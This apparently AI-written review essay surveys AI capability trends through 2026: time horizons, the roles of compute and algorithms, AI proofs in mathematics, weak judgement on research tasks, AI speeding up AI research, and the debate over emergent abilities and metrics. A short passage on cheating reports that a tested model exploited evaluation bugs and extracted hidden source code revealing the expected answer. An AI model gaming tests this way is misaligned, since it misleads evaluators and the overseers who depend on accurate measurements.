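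METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or a little more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, which come from a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week.

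The index and the time horizon agree quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula relating capability to task length, which gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The formula converts GPT-6 Astra's index score of 169 to about 57 hours. That is close to the reported week, given that the formula was fitted a year earlier to much weaker models.

Neither measure is very precise, however. METR's January 2026 tests included 31 tasks longer than eight hours, but staff had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The same proportional increase in task length also doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty.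 *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and part of the earlier growth was less impressive than it looked.

Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

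### How much of the gain came from training compute

The scores may have kept rising because developers used more compute or because they used it better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models within each family in the same way but with different amounts of compute, so differences within a family show roughly what compute adds on its own. On average, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 units of capability, or 9 points on the index.

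The best models overall had been improving by 0.55 units a year. Growth in compute of about 4.5-fold a year explained slightly less than half of this, and Ho and colleagues attribute the rest, about 0.30 units, to better algorithms. The algorithmic gain is equivalent to needing only a sixth as much compute each year for the same result. This estimate is very uncertain, since results from the three families are consistent with anything from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement.

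Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in his December 2026 article on pacing the frontier that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If outside estimates are also too high for the newest models, calculations like the one by Ho and colleagues will overstate compute's contribution.

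A rough calculation supports Kaplan. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took at most about 12 times as much compute to train, which should add around 10 points, so extra training compute alone would have produced a score of about 136. Epoch AI's table lists seven Claude models released between January and July 2026, and the lowest of them scored 152.

But "algorithms" in such calculations means everything except training compute, including better data and methods that teach a model to reason at length before answering. Long reasoning also takes compute, at a different stage. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it to find better algorithms. The evidence therefore weighs against the idea that larger training runs account for most recent progress, but it is much weaker against the broader claim that progress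 depends on having a lot of compute.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited more compute and more organisational investment when its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend on an internal index, according to Decrypt's October 2026 report *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. So at least one leading developer still gets noticeably better models by adding resources. The two accounts are compatible because developers can improve their models in different ways, and some better algorithms work best in large runs.

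### Mathematics beyond what people had proved

Open problems in mathematics avoid the main weakness of benchmarks, since nobody knows the answers in advance. Until recently, AI's results on them were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team including Javier Gómez-Serrano tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these improvements in a few months.

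AI models produced much stronger results in 2026 than before. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. That proof also settled two other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

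In September OpenAI published its proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. The agents had earlier work to build on. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had long studied fluids by adding artificial forces to the equations, and sometimes chose awkward forces to make a fluid behave strangely. The prize problem requires a smooth, well-behaved force. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used the related Euler equations to simulate a fluid in a cylinder, and its local rate of spin seemed to become infinite. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denies all the allegations. Until the dispute is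 settled, the proof is uncertain evidence about how original the agents were.

It is clearer who did what on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. The zeros of this function (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how irregularly prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros that matter for this lie on a single line. Norman Levinson proved in 1974 that more than a third of them do, Brian Conrey raised this to two-fifths in 1989, and mathematicians later reached 41.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the figure to 67.2%, drawing on decades of earlier research.

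That was a far bigger step than people had managed in the half-century since Levinson, but it did not amount to most of a proof. Even a figure of 100% would allow exceptions, because a few zeros among infinitely many make up 0% of the total. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* concluded at the time that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

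On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. People therefore supplied the question, more than a century of theory and much of the direction, and the model supplied at least one idea that the proof needed. The next day, the organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean and its main library endorsed the proof, saying they had "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

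Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) notes that no traditional paper accompanied it. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the proof is correct, but they can't say how new its ideas are. The 2026 proofs don't show a model creating a new field, so they leave open the suspicion that models can only recombine human concepts. But many of the best mathematicians had used the same concepts on these problems for decades without success, so even if the models only recombined them, they did so better than any person had.

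### Work that needs judgement

Models do much worse on tasks where a computer can't check the answer and success depends on someone's judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, although it had roughly tied the record on the Epoch index.

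With only 92 pairs, chance alone would often move a score by five points in either direction. The test is therefore too small to show that newer models are worse at this than older ones, and even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. The large gains on the index between August and November also brought no visible improvement on this test.

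METR found something similar when it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated the test designs of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

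Ordinary office work is an intermediate case. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. A high score on the index evidently does not guarantee that a model can do a particular job.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

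Poor judgement about research would limit an intelligence explosion, but AI could still speed up research by doing the parts with checkable results. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

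The figure depends heavily on how the data are analysed. Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Short-term changes on this kind of index can also mislead. When Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected some 38% of the time. METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

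If the estimate is right, AI must be making researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra points out that capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter about equally, effective labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra puts the present requirement at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

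These numbers partly support both sides of the argument about self-improvement. Getting twice the progress from ten times the labour is the kind of diminishing return that Thorstad expected. But progress still doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Google DeepMind reported no such speedup in October 2026. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if research keeps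 getting harder, because AI could then contribute a lot while only keeping progress at its old speed. In that case, Kavukcuoglu's remark would not be evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### What each side should have predicted

The strong version of the scaling hypothesis, that larger training runs are enough, implies that progress after early 2023 should have followed training compute. At 9 points for each tenfold increase, going from GPT-4's score to 174 would have taken more than 100,000 times GPT-4's compute. No developer has used anywhere near that much, so the models improved far more than this version implies. The weaker version, in which developers find new ideas as they need them, fits better. But it still requires scale to be the main driver, and Anthropic's models are evidence against that.

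The sceptics who expected a plateau did worse. Even if models had improved only at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 148. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that better text prediction guarantees new abilities, and that doubt still stands because so much of the improvement came from other methods. But people who used it to predict that AI would stall were wrong.

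Ord's point about tasks without checkable answers has held up best. It implied that models would do brilliantly at proofs and code and much less well at choosing research projects, which is roughly what happened. It also implies that the gap will persist until developers find a better way to train judgement. METR's improved ratings for test design are an early sign that the gap may be closing.

The disagreement about self-improvement should produce clearer predictions over the next year. If returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion, progress at Anthropic should go well beyond twice its old rate, even without faster growth in compute. If Thorstad is right, progress there should fall back toward the old rate, even as AI does more of the research.

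## The case that abilities appear suddenly and without warning

Premise 4 is that scaling brings abilities nobody can foresee. The case for it still depends largely on evidence collected in 2022 from models far weaker than today's.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) saw a paradox in how models scale. A model's loss on a broad collection of text fell so regularly with scale that companies could plan investments around it, but its score on a particular task might hardly change through several increases in size and then jump.

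One example is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got the right answer less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. On MMLU, a 57-subject exam where guessing gives 25%, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full model, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a family of models Google trained to write computer programs, the share of programs that worked grew very little as model size increased a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled.

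A jump on one task hardly affects the average loss. Suppose the answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million. If a model raises its probability for the right answer from 1% to 80%, its loss on those tokens drops by about 4.4, but its average loss drops by only 0.0000044. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a whole season. The comparison explains how a jump can go unnoticed in the average, but not why the ability jumps, which they said nobody knew.

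They also pointed out that a model may have abilities nobody has asked it to use. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that they could get it to discuss any topic. An ability can therefore surprise people even if it developed gradually.

### The 2022 survey of emergent abilities

Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases from published results. Most involved the GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM model families. The smallest model had about 2 million parameters and the largest, a version of Google's PaLM, had 540 billion. For abilities that met their definition, scores stay near chance until the models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance. They called this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as freezing.

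Many of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which a researcher shows the model a few solved examples and then a new question, without training it any further. For three of the tests, the table gives the compute of the last model near chance (or near zero, for arithmetic) and of the next larger model in the same family, which did clearly better:

| Test | Model family | Last model near chance | Next model | Increase in compute |
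|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short arithmetic | GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 2 times |
| Short arithmetic | LaMDA | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 5 times |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 14 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 8.5 × 10^21 | 5.6 × 10^23 | 66 times |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

The last column weakens the claim that these changes were sudden. Nobody had tested a Gopher model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so Gopher's MMLU score might have jumped somewhere in that range or climbed steadily by about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Smaller Gopher models had stayed near chance over a 17-fold increase in compute, so the trend did change, but two measurements can't show how abruptly. GPT-3's arithmetic results are better evidence because the models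 were closer together in size.

The arithmetic rows also show that the threshold for an ability varies between model families. With the same training compute, 2.3 × 10^22 operations, a GPT-3 model had begun to do these sums but a LaMDA model had not. Wei and colleagues found 14 other tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not. They suggested that PaLM's training data might have been better. A developer therefore couldn't tell from training compute alone whether a model had passed the threshold.

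The Word in Context test provides the best evidence that experts were surprised. In this test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. They proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM had the same basic design and kind of training objective as GPT-3, yet it passed the test once Google made it large enough.

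### How the list reached 137

People often cite a list of 137 emergent abilities to show how common such abilities are. The list comes from Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which counts 67 tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, 51 MMLU subjects, 7 tasks from individual papers and 12 techniques for prompting or training models.

Many of the 137 entries are related, so they can't be counted as independent discoveries. The 51 subjects all come from one exam, and 44 of them are listed because Chinchilla did well on them with 70 billion parameters but not with 7 billion. Almost a third of the list therefore comes from comparing two sizes of one model. To choose the BIG-bench tasks, two of the survey's authors reviewed the results for all 210 and agreed on which ones fitted the definition. They acknowledged that "near chance" was a matter of judgement and published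 their labels so that others could check them. An entry means only that some model scored well above chance, which can be far from doing the task reliably.

### Which tasks break through

BIG-bench was a joint project of 450 researchers at 132 institutions, who contributed tasks they thought were beyond the models of the time. According to Berti and colleagues, its creators measured steady improvement with scale as "linearity" and sudden improvement as "breakthroughness". *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the contributors, reports that performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that relied mainly on knowledge or memory, and that breakthroughs came on tasks with several steps or components, or with a brittle metric, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer.

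This pattern makes sense, but it has many exceptions. The survey classifies simple arithmetic as improving smoothly and a variant called "modified arithmetic" as emergent, as the pattern would suggest. But it also classifies a quiz on Hindu mythology as emergent, although the quiz mostly tests knowledge. Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by topic and found no clear trend. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, while topics such as analogies and emotional understanding had the highest shares. Many of the multi-step tasks were still too hard for every model, so they could not yet count as emergent.

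### A technique that hurt small models

Chain-of-thought prompting is the most striking case, because tests on small models alone would have led researchers to reject it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models eight arithmetic word problems with worked solutions, then a new problem to solve the same way. Models with about 100 billion parameters or more did better this way than when they answered directly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores more than doubled for the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they gave only an answer.

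The team also tested why the technique worked. The benefit disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, and when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The reasoning steps themselves seem to have helped, so a model had to be good enough to write mostly correct ones. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from the largest LaMDA model, 46% had reasoning that was almost right.

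Similarly, training models to follow instructions at first made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks but helped one with 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another group got this training to work with 11 billion parameters and a different network design. The size threshold for an ability can therefore fall once researchers know what they are looking for, so the ability may appear in a model that its developers have already tested and released.

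### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of emergence often combine three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that an ability is absent below some scale, that it appears sharply, and that nobody could have predicted it.

An ability can be absent at first and present later without having appeared suddenly or unpredictably. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have skills they lacked at the age of five but acquired them gradually. It is also unsurprising that a child who practises for years gets better.

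A change can also be sharp when the model already had the ability and everyone expected the improvement. If a model gets half of its sums right and its developer connects it to a calculator, its score will jump to nearly 100%.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) found in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* that jumps that come from scale can follow a pattern too. They trained a small neural network on BIG-bench results to predict a model's score from its family, its size, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. The network accounted for 94% of the variation on emergent tasks and 95% on the rest, and modified arithmetic was among the tasks it predicted best. However, its training data probably included the same jump in other models or with other prompts. When the researchers withheld whole model families and whole tasks together, the network accounted for only 86%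 of the variation across all tasks. The results don't show that anyone could have foreseen the first jump on a task.

Finally, people can fail to predict progress even when it is gradual and models already have some ability. CSET reports that researchers in a 2021 forecasting competition greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests by 2022, even though the forecasters could extrapolate from existing models' scores. Their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate.

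The 2022 survey made a strong case that some abilities are absent in smaller models, since many models failed tests that larger ones passed. Its case that these abilities appear suddenly was weaker because of the gaps in size between the models. The survey inferred that the abilities were unpredictable because, if every small model scores at chance, extending the trend predicts chance for larger models too. That is correct for that score, but another measurement might have given a warning. The survey itself noted that a metric without partial credit can hide gradual improvement, an explanation that other researchers later developed into the main objection to emergence.

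### Reasons to expect jumps

A model's performance on a task that needs several skills can improve much faster than any of the skills. Suppose a task takes five skills and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. If it applies each correctly half the time, independently of the others, it succeeds on 3% of attempts. At 80% reliability it succeeds on 33%, and at 95% on 77%. The success rate rises slowly at first and then quickly, but there is no true threshold.

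Some theories also include a real threshold. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network. A model can combine two skills if a chain of links connects them, and it can do a task if such chains connect all the skills the task needs. Mathematicians have long known that networks with random links change abruptly as links are added. If each skill has one link or fewer on average, the largest connected group contains a negligible share of the skills in a very large network. At 1.5 links per skill, it contains 58% of them, and at 2 links it contains 80%. The chance that four randomly chosen skills all belong to this group rises from almost zero at one link per skill to 12% at 1.5 links and 40% at 2.

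This would also explain an observation in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), that several skills tend to emerge at roughly the same time. When two large groups of skills connect, many tasks become possible at once. But the network is a simplification, and nobody can list a language model's skills and count the links between them. The information-theory paper also discusses a different definition of emergence, based on links between skills and pieces of text, which implies slow change with no threshold, so whether the theory predicts a jump depends partly on its assumptions.

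The depth of the network could also matter. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task requiring a certain number of consecutive steps may need at least roughly that many layers. A model that writes down intermediate results can take more steps, because it can use them to produce later tokens. This may be partly why chain-of-thought prompting helps.

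The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, inspired by Anderson's essay "More Is Different", made a broader argument in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He pointed to many systems in which a larger quantity produces a different kind of behaviour. A small piece of uranium does nothing special, but enough of it packed closely together starts a nuclear reaction. In a large, dense population, many people can specialise in work other than farming, though this change comes gradually. In AI, researchers proposed using statistics for translation in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, when storing large amounts of text had become much cheaper.

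Steinhardt concluded from a handful of such shifts, the most recent in 2020 and 2021, that trends in AI would probably break more and more often. He admitted that his examples might be a biased selection and that recent ones are easier to remember. His argument gives good reason not to assume that a larger system will behave like a smaller one, but much less reason to think that the difference must be unpredictable, since physicists can calculate how much uranium will sustain a reaction. However, they rely on a theory of nuclear reactions, and AI developers have no comparable theory of their models.

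### Whether the claim predicts anything

The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) object in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim about new abilities is too vague to test, unlike a scaling law for loss. Suppose someone says that larger models will unexpectedly gain new abilities, without saying which abilities or at what scale. Any new ability would confirm the claim, but a lack of new abilities wouldn't refute it, because the models might not be large enough yet.

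"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) listed dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which no model had beaten chance and called them prime candidates for future emergence. But it did not say how much compute any of them would need, and it allowed that some abilities might never emerge, so no result on those tasks could have contradicted it.

The objection succeeds against emergence as a theory of what larger models will do, but a warning that developers will be surprised is easier to test. Before training a model, its developers could write down the score they expect on each of a fixed set of tests. If their forecasts were repeatedly accurate, the warning would be wrong about the abilities those tests measure, though not necessarily about abilities that nobody thought to test. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that AI researchers register their hypotheses and methods in advance,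 as many social scientists do.

They also doubt that existing tests measure the right things. Correlations between people's test scores may not hold for machines, and nobody has a good theory of what a language model's abilities are for. A jump in a model's score on a test designed for people might therefore reflect something much narrower than the ability the test is supposed to measure.

### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

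Even a sudden and surprising new ability might not make a model more intelligent. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. They take intelligence to mean solving a wide range of problems quickly and with little effort, using a few adaptable ideas. They summarise this as "less is more", in contrast to Anderson's "more is different". A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic, but it can't adapt an idea from one kind of problem to another. A physicist who knows that gravity weakens with the square of distance can apply the same idea to electric charges and sound. The researchers think that language models have at best shown emergent capability.

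They also question the comparison with freezing water. Temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model includes an enormous collection of text and billions of parameters that training has adjusted. The text may have supplied much of the new ability piece by piece. A computer program can fail completely until its programmer writes the last part, and nobody calls its sudden success emergent. A jump in a test score could likewise mean only that the model has acquired the last missing piece, so they require evidence of a change inside the model.

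If Krakauer and colleagues are right, a long list of new abilities is poor evidence of progress toward superintelligence, because a system could keep gaining abilities without getting better at adapting ideas. But their distinction does much less to ease concerns about dangerous abilities, because a system could find security flaws in software by brute force without being intelligent in their sense.

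## The case that the jumps come from how abilities are measured

A model's test score depends partly on how researchers mark its answers. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the abilities reported in 2022 looked sudden because of harsh marking. The models had been improving steadily, they said, but earned almost no credit under the usual metrics until they could get whole answers right. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

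### How steady improvement turns into a jump

Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer counts only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10. A metric with partial credit would instead count the wrong tokens, which average 10 × (1 − p) per answer.

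| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first row and the second, the model's mistakes per answer fall by three, but its exact-match score reaches only 11%. A further drop of 1.9 mistakes per answer raises the score to 90%.

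Schaeffer and colleagues tie p to model size through a scaling law. The loss on a token is −ln p, so p = e^(−loss), and the exact-match score on an answer of L tokens is about e^(−L × loss). If loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the score is:

accuracy(N) ≈ exp(−(N/c)^α)^L

If each model in a series had half the loss per token of the one before (0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1), the models would get 0.03%, 2%, 14% and 37% of ten-token answers entirely right. A researcher who tested the first model on 100 such questions would almost certainly see no right answers, and might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

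Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though each answer is a single choice. They usually give full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising that option's probability from 45% to 55% changes the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, changes only from 0.30 to 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, in general, applying a threshold to a smoothly changing quantity can create an apparent jump. But the average score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size.

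Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's errors on different tokens are not independent. They use the equation as an approximation and test whether real models behave roughly as it predicts.

### Three tests of the explanation

The team first tested arithmetic, the best-known example of emergence. They gave four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply and pairs of four-digit numbers to add. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. But the improvement was gradual when the team scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer.

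They also wrote more test questions, because a small test can miss rare successes. Every model, including the smallest, gave exactly right answers more often than chance would. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit, as the equation predicts.

Berti and colleagues find these results less smooth than the paper suggests. The chart of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. There was also no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, which makes smooth improvement as hard to show as a sudden jump.

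For other model families, the Stanford team relied mostly on published BIG-bench scores. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases of emergence that Wei had labelled by hand. The team took this as a sign that emergence comes from the metrics rather than the tasks or models. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if researchers had scored most BIG-bench tasks with those two metrics anyway.

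The count of five metrics also depends on a strict test for a jump. The team divided a model family's total improvement by the typical change from one size to the next, and according to Berti and colleagues, the result had to exceed 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. As a more direct check, the team rescored some of LaMDA's multiple-choice results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. But this check covered only three tasks, and one of them had shown no jump under the original metric.

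Some of the published jumps may be due to chance. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, which makes roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper says about a million). Anyone who searches that many curves will probably find a few that seem to jump because of noise.

In the last test, the team tried to create jumps on purpose. Nobody had reported sudden abilities in image models, so the team trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the team counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability" to reconstruct images seemed to appear at a particular network size. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they scored only if they got several characters right. These experiments show that a metric can create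 a jump without any sudden change in the network, but not that this happened in each of the language-model cases.

### How much the metric explains

The equation implies that, on a logarithmic scale of model size, a longer answer moves the rise in accuracy to larger models but doesn't make it steeper. The steepness depends only on how quickly the loss on that task falls as models grow.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition give a rough idea of that speed. The model scored 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. The negative logarithms of these scores, which approximate the loss on a whole answer, are 2.53 and 0.22, so loss fell by a factor of about 11 while the model grew 13.5 times. This implies a power law with an exponent of about 0.93. At 6 billion parameters, the same curve gives a score of a little over 0.5%, and models below that size did score under 1%. One smooth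 curve fits all the reported scores, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument.

But the curve is far steeper than the one for average loss. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the penalty for limited model size shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.35. If the loss on addition had fallen that slowly, raising accuracy from 8% to 80% would have taken a model about 1,000 times as large. Exact-match scoring explains why the score looked flat and then rose sharply, but not why addition improved so much faster than prediction in general. A developer who knew only the average scaling law would have expected the improvement only in a much larger model.

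Slides from a Stanford seminar, the ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), raise a similar doubt. The argument depends on a scaling law, and it is unclear whether many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of the probabilities of single tokens. Addition fits the argument unusually well because its answers are short strings of digits. A good business plan can be worded in many ways, so there is no single correct sequence of tokens.

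### When only a complete answer is useful

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often the right metric. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and not much use. Berti and colleagues illustrate how arbitrary partial credit can be with the sum of 4,237 and 5,487, which is 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, so its edit distance is small, but its answer is off by 7,000.

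Many dangerous tasks also require every step to succeed. The arithmetic for a ten-token answer applies to a ten-step attack on a computer system. The attack would usually fail if the model were 80% reliable at each step and usually work if it were 99% reliable. So a jump on an all-or-nothing metric can reflect a real jump in danger, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly.

A smooth metric could still warn of a jump, but only if someone uses it beforehand. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. The 2022 survey had found that loss on some tasks improved while accuracy stayed near chance, but the researchers still couldn't use the loss to predict when accuracy would rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that Schaeffer and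 colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will jump, or when. Li said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

With enough possible metrics to choose from, a researcher who already knows where a jump occurred can often find one that makes it look gradual. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which researchers would fit a curve to a smooth measure using only models below the jump, predict the size at which the harsh score will rise sharply, and compare the prediction with what happens. Researchers have made some progress on using small models in this way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that measures based on the probability of the right answer made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target compute.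 But the task was to choose between collections of training data, which is easier than forecasting when a new ability will appear.

Schaeffer drew a much bolder conclusion in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper doesn't establish this, because it re-scores the results of existing models on tasks already known to show a jump. It also explicitly does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

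### Jumps that remain under partial credit

Scores on some tasks rose sharply even under metrics that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four such tasks from the 2022 survey: modified arithmetic, questions about chemical elements, translation between French and English, and transcribing words into the International Phonetic Alphabet.

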